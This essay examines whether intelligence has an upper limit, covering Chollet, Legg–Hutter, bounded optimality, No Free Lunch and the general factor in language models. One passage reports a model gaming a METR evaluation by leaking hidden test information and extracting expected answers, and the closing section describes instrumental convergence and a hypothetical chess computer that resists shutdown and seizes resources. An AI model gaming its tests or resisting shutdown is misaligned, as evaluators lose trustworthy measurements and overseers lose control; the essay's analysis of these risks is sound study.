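- Copies can share what they learn almost directly, where people have to put it into words.

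Genewein and colleagues make the claim most firmly about large groups of AI systems. They argue that a million copies of a program that reasons only as well as a person might outperform any human organisation, though they grant that running more copies doesn't make an individual model more intelligent. Hutter is less confident about groups. Ant colonies seem more intelligent than ants, but he doesn't think it's obvious that intelligence keeps increasing with the size of the group, and he sees no clear tendency for decisions to improve as more people take part. How much extra copies help will depend on how well they work together.

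Extra computing power also has to be used well. Genewein and colleagues say that searching through more possibilities fails on almost every realistic problem, including chess, and that breakthroughs come from finding ways to search less. They also report Neil Lawrence's argument that human intelligence benefits from slow communication, which forces people to form compact models of the world and of each other. A machine that can exchange enormous amounts of data may never need such models and so may not develop them. Training on human writing seems to supply some of them, but Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear whether that is enough.

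Some writers now suspect a limit of another kind, because AI systems have become so capable while daily life has changed so little. *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, written shortly after an AI model disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture in mathematics, describes this puzzle. It reports that Ruxandra Teslo attributes the slow change to governance and other bottlenecks, while others propose that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. Slow change is compatible with either explanation. It is also compatible with a maximum far above human intelligence, because limits on experiments and construction would slow down even a system that reasoned perfectly.

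### Efficiency and experience

François Chollet, the AI researcher who wrote *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), thinks it is a misconception to treat intelligence as a quantity like height. In a post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he calls it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares improving it to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly spherical, further work on it makes very little difference.

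The ratio compares the experience a learner receives with the general understanding it gains. Suppose the best possible learner needs ten examples to master a new kind of puzzle. A person who needs twelve is 83 per cent efficient, and even the best machine would need only two fewer. If the person needs 1,000, they are 1 per cent efficient, and a machine could be up to a hundred times as efficient.

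Chollet and the believers in superintelligence can agree that such an optimum exists. Towell identifies it with *Solomonoff induction*, the prediction method that AIXI uses. Genewein and colleagues say that this method makes the fewest mistakes on average over all computable environments. The two sides disagree about how far humans are from the optimum, and according to Towell, Chollet believes that we are already close.

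In support of Chollet, Towell says that people score about 85 per cent on ARC, a set of puzzles Chollet designed to test learning from a few examples, and that AI systems did significantly worse. That gap has closed on the original version of the test, where OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 per cent in December 2024 using a very large amount of computing power. Even while people were ahead, their lead showed only that they needed fewer examples than the machines of the time, not how few the best possible learner would need.

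Even if Chollet is right about efficiency, machines could still become far more capable than us, because what a learner knows depends on how much experience it has as well as how well it uses that experience. A thousand copies of a machine that learns exactly as efficiently as the village trader could each run a stall in a different town for a year and then pool what they learned. Each copy would then have the benefit of a thousand years of trading, with the same conversion ratio as before. Speed, memory and copying have physical limits too, but Hutter judges that present computers are very far from them.

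Chollet answers that people can get most of these benefits from tools such as notebooks, databases and calculators. Towell thinks this is the weakest part of Chollet's argument. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can still think about only seven or so at a time, and there are about 1.5 million billion ways to choose seven items from 500. A pattern that involves hundreds of variables at once might not show up in any group of seven. Towell's example is protein folding, in which thousands of parts affect one another at once. Biologists worked on the problem for decades with supercomputers before the AI system AlphaFold predicted the structures.

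AlphaFold is also a tool that people built, so Chollet could cite it in support of his view. Towell worries that its users get the answer without being able to follow how the system reached it. As with the physicist and his computer, we can ask whether a biologist with AlphaFold is more intelligent than one without it. Clearly, the biologist has become more capable, and most of the increase came from the machine.

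Towell also uses the "No Free Lunch" theorem to argue that human thinking must be poor at whatever evolution didn't prepare us for. The theorem doesn't establish that, because we can't infer from a result about averages how well people do on any particular unfamiliar problem. Protein folding is better evidence, because it is a specific problem that people failed to solve and on which a machine made progress.

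It is hard to say whether speed and memory are part of intelligence or only aid it. Hutter imagines two programs that give identical answers, one faster than the other, and asks whether the faster one is more intelligent. If an entire virtual world ran a million times faster, its inhabitants would notice no change in themselves, but an inhabitant who alone ran faster would have longer to think before each decision and would probably decide better. Speed matters on the bounded-skill view, which counts time as one of the conditions of a task. Chollet's definition leaves speed out, so his upper limit is less informative about what a machine could do.

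### The case against a single line

All of this assumes that we can place humans, machines and the maximum possible intelligence on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) deny this in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but they think there are far too many kinds of goal and environment to combine into one number without arbitrary choices. On their view, the vertical axis of any graph of exponential growth in intelligence is therefore arbitrary.

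Suppose we divide all thinking into types of task, give each type a weight, and calculate a total. One such model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another, about equally plausible, would give it a very different score. Leike and Hutter proved that this problem of weights arises for the complete set of computable environments, and here it also arises for the tasks that people and machines actually face.

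Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider it unprincipled, though natural, to give more weight to what humans do well. Humans function in a small range of places, and most of our plans would fail in the deep sea or in midair. We can't communicate with dolphins by echolocation or calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads. A dolphin that rated us less intelligent for this would be making the same mistake as a person who entered a self-driving car in a chess tournament and called it stupid.

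They argue that AI systems have "strange intelligence", an unfamiliar mixture of superhuman abilities and surprising gaps. For example, an image classifier may confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. If intelligence could be measured on a single scale, one such mistake might show that the system was far below us. But people fall for optical illusions, and nobody treats that as proof that they lack general intelligence.

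The usual reply is that abilities do go together, at least in people. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* cites a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test. This means that variation in one score accounts for about half of the variation in the other. A single scale is therefore useful for comparing school-leavers, but we can infer little about machines from this correlation or from the general factor.

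Another reply accepts that intelligence has many dimensions but denies that this offers much comfort. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* takes this reply from "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines", a parody arguing that no machine could be larger than a human because "largeness" might mean height or many other things. A cargo ship is taller, heavier and longer than a person, so we can call it larger without deciding how to weight the measurements. Similarly, we can call a machine more intelligent than the engine, the trader and the physicist if it beats each of them at their own work.

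The parody is a good objection to the claim that superintelligence is impossible because intelligence has no single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict, more modestly, that humans will probably keep some advantages as long as our minds and AI systems have different designs. The lack of a scale doesn't establish that prediction either, because a machine could have a different design and still beat us at everything. But without a single scale, the gap between human performance and the best possible performance may vary from task to task. People can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, chess engines play far better than we do, and nobody knows what perfect performance would look like in running a government.

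## Intelligence as bounded and situated skill

The bounded-skill view combines four claims. Thinking takes time and memory, and every real agent has limited amounts of both. A method that works well in one setting can work badly in another. Much of what looks like one person's skill depends on their body, their tools and the institutions around them. And intelligence is how efficiently somebody acquires skills, not how skilled they already are. Different researchers made these claims for different reasons, and any of them could be true without the others.

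### Limited time and memory

Herbert Simon, who studied how people and organisations make decisions, pointed out that real people and firms have limited time and ability to deliberate, although economists' models assumed that they always choose perfectly. His main alternative was *satisficing*, which means searching until one finds something that meets a preset standard, called the *aspiration level*, and then stopping.

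Suppose the village trader needs a mule. Each mule for sale would leave her between 0 and 100 coins better off, with every amount equally likely, and each inspection costs her 2 coins in lost trade. If she buys the first mule she sees, she gains 48 coins on average. If she insists on the best mule in the country, the search will cost more than any mule is worth. When the best mule so far is worth *a* coins, inspecting one more improves on it by an average of (100 − *a*)²/200 coins. This equals the 2-coin cost of an inspection when *a* is 80, so she should take the first mule worth at least 80. She then gains an average of 80 coins after search costs. If each inspection cost 8 coins, she should take the first mule worth at least 60.

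Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), observe that such calculations adjust the aspiration level but leave the rest of the method alone. They wanted to find the best way for an agent to think, given the machine that it thinks with. A program is *bounded-optimal* for a machine M and a set of environments E if no other program that M can run has a higher value of

V(l, M, E)

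where l is the program. V is the expected value of what happens when M runs l, averaged over the environments according to how likely each one is. The designer supplies these probabilities and also decides what counts as valuable.

Legg and Hutter's score is a weighted average of the same kind, but it ignores how much computation an agent needs. Russell and Subramanian's measure scores a program running on a particular machine, so slow thinking lowers its score. They illustrate the difference with chess on a personal computer. A program that searches every line of play to the end would find the perfect move, but it might take 10^50 times too long and would lose on time. No program on a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can play perfectly. But the computer can hold only a finite number of programs, a number with about 20 million digits, so at least one of them must have the best expected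 results under tournament rules, though nobody knows which.

They work out the best program in full for simpler jobs, such as sorting mail, where a machine must read an address and choose a bin before the next letter arrives. In one example, the program can use three procedures. The first takes 2 seconds and its decisions are worth 0.2 on average, the second takes 5 seconds and is worth 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and is worth 0.7. With a guaranteed 10 seconds, the slowest is best. But if the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment within those 10 seconds, the slowest has only a 30% chance of finishing in time, so its expected value is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The 5-second procedure has a 50% chance and an expected value of 0.25, and no sequence of the three does better.

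On a machine twice as fast, the slowest procedure needs only 3.5 seconds, so it is worth 0.455 and overtakes the middle one, which is worth 0.375. Every machine therefore has a best possible program, but a faster machine that can run the same programs has a limit at least as high, and usually higher. Limited resources explain why an agent in a hurry should think differently from one with time to spare, but they give no reason to expect machines to stop near the human level.

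### Methods that fit their surroundings

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd argued in *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart* (1999) that a longer calculation is often no better than a shorter one, even when there is time for it. They call a method *ecologically rational* when it suits the structure of the environment in which someone uses it.

Their best-known example is a rule called *take-the-best*. Suppose the trader has to decide which of two strangers is more likely to repay a loan. She has a rough ranking of several signs of reliability: whether the person repaid an earlier loan, owns land, has a trade, and comes from nearby. She looks at the most useful sign first. If it favours one stranger, she chooses that stranger and ignores the other signs. If it doesn't, she goes on to the next sign.

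The fuller calculation is multiple regression, which uses past cases to estimate how much weight to give each sign and then adds up all the weighted signs. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared regression with take-the-best on 20 real data sets, including city populations and school dropout rates. Regression was slightly more accurate on the cases used to set its weights, at 77 per cent correct against 75, but take-the-best was more accurate on new cases, at 71 per cent against 68.

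Regression lost its lead because it had too few past cases for the number of weights it had to estimate, so some of its weights reflected accidents that didn't recur. This problem would shrink with thousands of past loans. The pattern of weights also matters. If the true weights of four signs are 8, 4, 2 and 1, the later signs together can never outweigh an earlier one, because 4 + 2 + 1 is less than 8. Take-the-best then gives the same answers as the full sum with much less work. If the weights are 4, 3, 3 and 2, two minor signs together can outweigh the first, and someone who stops at the first sign will make mistakes that the full sum avoids.

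The trader's rule is therefore good or bad only relative to her customers and her records. But a person who could tell when to use take-the-best and when to use regression would do better across many villages than someone who knew only one method, and the goal-achievement view would count that as greater intelligence. Ecological rationality is a strong argument against ranking methods in the abstract, but a weaker one against ranking agents that can choose their methods.

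### Skill in bodies, tools and institutions

In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks built insect-like robots that walked over rough ground without a central plan or map. Simple controllers connected the sensors to the legs, and the robot's behaviour came from how these controllers interacted with each other and the ground. Brooks argued that a robot often doesn't need an internal model of the world because it can look at the world instead. Russell and Subramanian judge agents by what they do, partly to allow for his position that a system can do the right thing without reasoning or planning.

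For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman filmed beginners trying to use a photocopier with a built-in help system. The system followed its designers' plan of what a user should do at each stage. It could detect only a few things, such as a pressed button or an open cover, so it carried on with its instructions even when users had misunderstood them and were doing something else. Suchman concluded that people use plans as aids, and that much of the skill lies in responding to whatever happens as they carry them out.

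Edwin Hutchins went further in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), his study of navigation on a US Navy ship. He treated the whole team, with its instruments, as the system that did the thinking. Near land, some sailors took bearings on landmarks, others passed on and recorded the numbers, and another drew the lines on a chart to find where they crossed. No sailor worked out the ship's position alone, and drawing the lines on the chart replaced a trigonometric calculation.

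If he is right, we can't fully say how intelligent the navigator is until we decide whether to include the chart and the crew. The same applies to an AI system, which may do far more with a web browser, a laboratory or a thousand copies of itself than it does alone. The claim that skill is spread across people and tools doesn't limit how capable the whole system can become, because charts, crews and laboratories can all improve. But it does mean that we can't predict what a machine will achieve by testing it in isolation.

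### Efficiency in acquiring skill

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. Priors are what the system has before it starts learning, such as built-in knowledge. Experience is the practice or data it receives. Generalisation difficulty is how far a new task differs from what the system has already met. Roughly, a system scores highly if it reaches a given level of skill on unfamiliar tasks from few priors and little experience.

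Suppose two apprentices are equally good at judging grain, but one grew up in a grain shop and the other first saw a sack of barley last month. A test of skill would rank them equal. Under Chollet's definition, the newcomer counts as more intelligent because they reached the same skill with less experience. For the same reason, Chollet isn't impressed by high scores that come from enormous amounts of training data.

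Chollet's definition of intelligence as a conversion ratio refers to a scope of tasks, so someone still has to choose the tasks and their weights. Unlike bounded optimality, it also leaves out time. On Chollet's measure, a machine that masters a puzzle from ten examples after a week of computation scores higher than one that needs 10,000 examples but finishes in a second. If examples are plentiful and the puzzle must be solved by lunchtime, the second machine is the bounded-optimal choice.

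### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

Several supporters of the bounded-skill view claim that general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They cite the *No Free Lunch theorem* for search and optimisation problems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997.

The theorem concerns a finite number of places to look, each of which has one of a finite number of values. A problem is a function f that assigns a value to every place. A search method looks at one place after another, never visits the same place twice, and may use the values it has seen to decide where to look next. Take any two methods, A and B, any number of looks m, and any series d of m values. Then

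Σ P(d | f, m, A) = Σ P(d | f, m, B)

where the sum covers every possible function f, and P is the probability that the method sees exactly that series of values. In other words, if every possible problem counts equally, all search methods have the same chance of seeing any given series of values. They therefore have the same average performance on any measure that depends only on the values they find.

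An example with three boxes shows why. Each box either contains a coin or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. Anyone who opens two boxes will find at least one coin in six of the eight, whatever rule they use. The first box they open has a coin in four arrangements, and the second has a coin in two of the other four. A clever rule for choosing the second box can't help, because the contents of one box are no guide to the contents of another.

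Now suppose the middle box contains a coin whenever any box does. Only five arrangements remain possible. If these are equally likely, someone who opens the middle box first finds a coin immediately in four cases out of five, while someone who opens the left box first does so in two. The theorem no longer applies, because it requires an average over all eight arrangements.

In its general form, the theorem gives equal weight to all problems, and the overwhelming majority of them have no pattern. For example, ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, so there are 2^1024 yes-or-no rules for them, a number with 309 digits. Nearly all of these rules have no description much shorter than a complete list of the answers. A rule such as "yes if the third switch is on" is extremely rare among them, but it is the kind of rule people actually encounter.

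Yudkowsky makes this point with coin tosses in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Someone who regards every sequence of heads and tails as equally likely will see a thousand heads in a row and still give even odds on the next toss. *Laplace's rule of succession* does better in a world with regularities. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next toss a probability of heads of

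(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, the rule gives tails a one-in-six chance, and after a thousand heads and no tails, less than one in a thousand. It includes no assumption about which way a coin is biased. With a fair coin, its estimate soon settles near one half, and it loses very little.

Yudkowsky uses this to rank methods by generality. A rule that always predicts heads with a probability of 0.73 is ideal only for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule can learn any fixed bias. A person can also spot a repeating pattern of one head and two tails, where Laplace's rule would only learn that heads come up a third of the time. Solomonoff induction, the prediction method behind AIXI, can learn any sequence that a short program generates, though no computer can run it. Each method does worse than another in some conceivable world, but in a world as regular as ours, the later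 ones succeed with a wider range of coins.

The theorem implies only that every learner has to make assumptions and that no learner can be best at everything. How much the problems of medicine, trade and engineering have in common, and how many of them one learner could master, are empirical questions. Yudkowsky quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's remark that citing the theorem to show anything useful about the limits of AI "is not a promising sign".

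### Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

Chollet had used the theorem in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, two years before his book-length definition. Yudkowsky answered it almost line by line. Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, responded in a blog post that agreed with some of it.

Chollet argues that all intelligence is specialised. He wrote that an octopus is specialised in being an octopus, and a human in being human, and he doubted that a human brain would survive for long in an octopus's body. Yudkowsky replied that humans have walked on the Moon and octopuses haven't. The same laws of physics hold there, so learning from past experience still works. People can also fly planes, though evolution didn't prepare them to. The Moon landings are good evidence that human abilities transfer to environments very different from those they evolved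 in. They also fit Hutchins's view rather well, since the astronauts took their air with them and relied on a vast organisation to get there and back.

Chollet also argued that a brain can't become intelligent without the right surroundings. Children who grow up in the wild, he said, never acquire language or other human behaviour, so improving a mind's design wouldn't be enough to increase its intelligence. Yudkowsky accepts that learning requires some experience, but says this doesn't mean it requires a lot or must be slow. The Go program AlphaGo started from a large store of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from none, played against itself for three days, and became far better than any human. But Go has exact rules, and a computer can play millions of games quickly. Someone learning to run a hospital can't practise like that, so the example shows how fast learning can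 be when experience is easy to get, but not how often that will be the case.

Chollet argued that if the brain were decisive, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems nobody else could and would take over the world. Barak agrees that intelligence has seldom been enough to make an individual influential, and mentions the sad life of the prodigy William James Sidis. Yudkowsky thinks human differences are too small to settle the matter. Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster, and it couldn't have contained complex new machinery. If a mental ability depended on ten genetic parts, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too rare for evolution to build it. He adds that by Chollet's reasoning, the smartest chimpanzees' failure to build rockets would prove that humans couldn't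 build them either.

The comparison with chimpanzees refutes the assumption that minds cannot exceed the range of human ability, but it is less clear that it shows what a single superior brain can do. Humans built rockets only after many generations had accumulated writing, mathematics and industry. Chollet regards this accumulation as the real source of human power.

Chollet also argues that no individual has designed an AI greater than themselves, because only a civilisation can do that, and that the same will be true of future AI systems. Yudkowsky argues that one agent can sometimes surpass what a civilisation has achieved. AlphaGo Zero surpassed everything people had learned about Go, and in 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of players who discussed each move online with the help of four chess masters. Yudkowsky also imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster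 but can't run physical experiments any faster, and guesses that progress might speed up by a factor of 50. On that guess, bottlenecks would absorb most of the extra speed, but the acceleration would still be enormous. Barak similarly says that simulating even average people, in larger numbers and at higher speed, would speed up scientific discovery.

Finally, Chollet says that self-improving systems are common and never explode. An empire uses its strength to gain more strength, an investor uses money to make money, and science produces tools for doing science. He argues that such systems always meet bottlenecks, so in practice they grow linearly or level off. Barak sides with Yudkowsky on this point, and says that science has accelerated because computers help physicists and physics helps to build computers. Yudkowsky points to the world economy, which has grown exponentially because people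 deliberately find ways around bottlenecks. He largely accepts that recent scientific progress has been linear, but blames human bureaucracies. The economic evidence counts against Chollet's claim that such growth is always linear. It doesn't show that growth will be explosive, since an economy that grows by 3 per cent a year takes 23 years to double.

Yudkowsky says at the start that he is judging Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion. He does that well, because Chollet claimed an explosion was impossible, but his premises show only that experience, cooperation and bottlenecks would slow it down. The important question is how much they would slow it down, which neither of them could calculate. Barak doubts that "intelligence" is a helpful concept for thinking about the danger. He expects people to build technology that they can't predict and that might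 destroy them, but he would rather ask what a given system may do than how intelligent it is.

### General, universal and superhuman adaptable intelligence

The argument about specialisation returned in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, which he said people are terrible at because they can't remember enough positions to search through them.

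Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from, but argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described brains and large AI models as approximate *Turing machines*, idealised computers that can run any program given enough time and memory. He thought it more remarkable that people had invented chess than that they play it imperfectly. Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right.

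Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth co-author responded in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They accept the distinction between universal and general intelligence but say that humans have neither. *Universal intelligence*, as Legg and Hutter defined it, is the ability to act well in all computable environments. *General intelligence*, as they understand Hassabis, is the ability to adapt to any computable task with enough time and resources. Even if brains are roughly Turing machines, which they don't think is obvious, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. People don't notice the rest because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

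Both sides rely on a standard that is too easy to meet. A pocket calculator with a programming language would be a Turing machine if it had unlimited memory, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. An agent that could learn anything eventually might still learn little in a lifetime, which is why Russell and Subramanian included the machine an agent runs on in their definition. Every finite system also handles only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, as the example of the ten switches suggests. This is true of both an octopus and a physicist, so it can't explain the difference between them. It is more useful to compare the problems each can learn to solve in realistic conditions, and Hassabis and LeCun may disagree less about that than they suppose.

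Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to replace the goal of artificial general intelligence with *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. This is a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They think specialised systems will usually outperform general ones, since a system with limited resources can do better at one task if it doesn't also have to do others. They argue that AlphaFold succeeded because its designers built and trained it for one scientific problem, protein folding.

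Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that an agent with finite energy and an infinite number of tasks would have almost no energy for each. This assumes that learning one task doesn't help with the next, but a child who has learned to read doesn't have to learn again for each new book. They acknowledge that training on several tasks can improve performance when the tasks share structure, and harm it when the tasks compete. Whether specialists will outperform generalists therefore depends on how much structure useful tasks share, which can't be determined from the No Free Lunch theorem they cite.

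Their own proposal has to get around the theorem in the same way, because no system adapts faster than any other when averaged over all possible problems. They count only useful tasks, but leave it to others to define usefulness. Measuring speed also raises a difficulty that Chollet's definition was meant to avoid, because a system may pick up a skill quickly only because it had already learned most of it.

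The paper emphasises specialisation, but it doesn't predict that machines will have only modest abilities. A system that could quickly learn to exceed people at everything they do would be a superintelligence once it exceeded them by a wide margin. Someone can reject the word "general", as LeCun does, and still aim for a machine that overtakes humans in every area.

### Whether abilities go together

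People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, as the general factor shows, so skills are less separate than the bounded-skill view sometimes suggests. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, Scott Alexander argues that "intelligence" is a useful word for a bundle of correlated abilities, just as "strength" is. Nobody can say whether a champion boxer or a champion bodybuilder is stronger in every respect, but both are stronger than the average grandmother. He notes that verbal and mathematical SAT scores have a correlation of 0.72, close to the 0.76 between the grip strengths of people's two hands.

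The comparison slightly favors intelligence, since gripping with the left hand and gripping with the right are nearly the same task. But it counters the objection that a concept is meaningless without an exact scale. Alexander then imagines a box of steroids with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open it can become stronger, so a "strength explosion" makes sense without any mysterious essence of strength. Similarly, he says, a machine good enough at designing computer chips could help build better machines. He claims only that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, not that one will happen.

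We can also look for a general factor in AI models by treating the models as test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75 per cent of the variation in 156 language models' scores on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70 per cent in another collection of scores, though up to three factors passed the usual statistical test. Both shares are well above the typical figure in people, which is about 40 per cent. Models that do better on one of these benchmarks usually do better on the others.

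The correlations may exaggerate how general the models are. Among schoolchildren of different ages, those with bigger feet know more words, because older children have more of both. AI models likewise improve at everything from one year to the next. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, examined 96 versions of recent models on 12 benchmarks and found that all the correlations were positive and that a single component explained 79 per cent of the variation. Release dates accounted for about half of the differences between models on the main factor. When Zhu removed the effect of release date from the scores, that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5 per cent to about 60 per cent.

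The adjustment for release date is hard to interpret because newer models really are better, so the date is partly a measure of progress. Even so, a large common factor remained after the adjustment. Zhu also tested whether one overall number was enough to predict a model's score on a benchmark left out of the analysis. Using three factors instead reduced the prediction error on tests that resemble paid work, but only by 0.037, on a scale where guessing the average every time gives an error of about 1. The advantage disappeared and even reversed with another family of prediction methods. One number does seem to capture most of what these benchmarks measure, though some small but real differences remain.

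*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a different method. It gives each model a single capability score, which predicts benchmark results well but can't show whether a model is better in one field than another. It cites an analysis in which Burnham found a second pattern and named it "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models, which tended to be strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

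The common factor might also be getting weaker. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) grouped models by release period and compared their scores on four benchmarks. One component explained 92 per cent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to train models for long chains of reasoning. However, the later group contains only four models, so one component would explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. Krakauer agrees that the sample is too small to confirm the trend.

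There is a deeper reason not to read too much into a general factor in either direction. Krakauer points out that, as with people, the factor may summarise the correlations without causing them. Language models have similar designs, learn from much of the same text, and come from companies that try to raise the same benchmark scores. Any of these could make their abilities rise together. The samples also leave out specialised machines such as chess engines and AlphaFold, which would weaken the correlations if included. For this kind of reason, Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that an excellent result on one type of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't justify assuming broad ability.

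Language models are nevertheless some evidence against the claim that specialisation must win, because they are broad systems that have improved at many things at once. This fits Alexander's expectation that larger models with more data will get better across a wide range of tasks. But abilities can improve together without one improving the other, just as children's feet and vocabularies both grow with age. To find out whether a machine that became much better at designing AI systems would also become better at politics or medicine, researchers would have to train it on the first and test it on the others.

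## Whether open-ended growth assumes a goal nobody has specified

Researchers need a test of medicine to find out whether a machine that designs AI systems is also improving at medicine. They can write one because people already know what they want from a doctor. But predictions of open-ended growth describe machines that keep becoming more intelligent after passing every test anyone has written, and it isn't obvious what those machines would be getting better at.

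The objection has four steps:

1. One agent is more intelligent than another only by some standard.
2. On the goal-achievement view, goals supply the standard, because the more intelligent agent is the one that is better at achieving them.
3. Open-ended growth would take machines beyond every task that people have stated, and nobody has said what the goals are there.
4. At that point, "more intelligent" either has no meaning or refers to growth on a stand-in measure, such as computing power, money or test scores.

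The first two steps are hard to dispute. Hutter finds it hard, perhaps impossible, to define rationality without a goal. He would not consider a program very intelligent if it produced one true statement after another but had no way of deciding which were worth having.

Majumdar (2026) reaches a similar conclusion more formally in *The Relativity of AGI*. He measures a system's generality by its average performance over a specified family of tasks, weighted by specified odds of meeting each one, within a set budget of computation, memory, data, time and tools. Without these details, he argues, the claim that a system has general intelligence is "not false but undefined". He applies this to the claim that a machine can solve any problem. Taken literally, "any problem" includes problems that no program can solve, such as determining whether any given program will eventually stop. If we exclude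 those, the claim's meaning depends on which problems remain.

The third step is weaker, because somebody may still be able to state a goal that nobody has stated so far. Nobody in 1400 wanted to read DNA, but we can now say that a modern laboratory does it better than anyone could have then. Two future machines might likewise differ in how well they do tasks that don't exist yet, and someone might later measure the difference. The argument therefore doesn't rule out growth beyond present tasks, but it does show that a prediction of machines "a million times more intelligent" than us is incomplete until the forecaster says what the machines will be better at.

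### One model with three scores

Goals can be unclear even in a test with written instructions. The research group METR (2026) found this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports a model's *50% time horizon*. This is how long people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. The test used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

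GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model put code into its interim submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gives more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, and excluding the cheating attempts gives 71 hours. Transformer notes that the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

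The 11.3-hour and 270-hour figures come from the same attempts by the same model. The lower figure applies if the goal was to solve the problem as intended, and the higher one if it was to get a passing score by any means. If the score were the reward, Legg and Hutter's formula would give the model full credit for cheating.

Unclear goals don't explain all of the spread. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, so the 95% confidence interval around the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. The 270-hour estimate is also far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems. An evaluator can resolve the ambiguity about cheating by adopting a rule, as METR does, but nobody has written rules for tasks that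 don't exist yet.

### Averaging over every goal

One reply is that we don't need to state a goal if we include all of them. The Legg–Hutter score covers every computable environment, including tasks that nobody has thought of, so it remains defined however far machines go beyond human work. But someone still has to choose how much each goal counts. The weights depend on the choice of programming language, and changing the language can change them enough to reverse a ranking.

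Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) argue in *Open Ended Intelligence* that a "universal goal" combining every possible goal is absurd, because whatever an agent did to achieve some of those goals would work against others. If the village trader fills her barn with grain, for example, she fails at the goal of having an empty barn.

This is a good objection to an agent that pursues every goal at once, but not to an average over goals. Legg and Hutter's agents face one environment at a time and learn from its rewards what to do. An agent that always fills the barn would succeed completely at one of the trader's two goals and fail completely at the other, averaging one half. An agent that noticed which result brought rewards could score close to 1 on both, and it is coherent to measure that adaptability.

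The Legg–Hutter score may not be what people have in mind when they predict enormous growth. It has a maximum, and a machine could raise its score by improving in environments that neither it nor anyone else will ever encounter.

### What helps with most goals

We might instead look for things that are useful whatever the goal turns out to be. An agent wants a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it helps to achieve other goals. The trader may want money only to buy a house, pay for her children's school or retire early, and she can sensibly start saving before she has chosen among them.

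*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to adopt the same instrumental goals. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed the idea. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, retell Omohundro's example of a computer whose only goal is to play chess as well as possible. The computer works out that more computing power would help, that it needs electricity, and that it can't play if somebody switches it off. It might even conclude that the safest way to win is to take all the electricity or kill everyone. Nobody gave it these aims, which are only means to playing better chess.

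Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put the idea into mathematical form. They describe the world as a set of *states*, with actions that lead from one to another. A goal is a *reward function*, which gives each state a number. They measure the power of a state s by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

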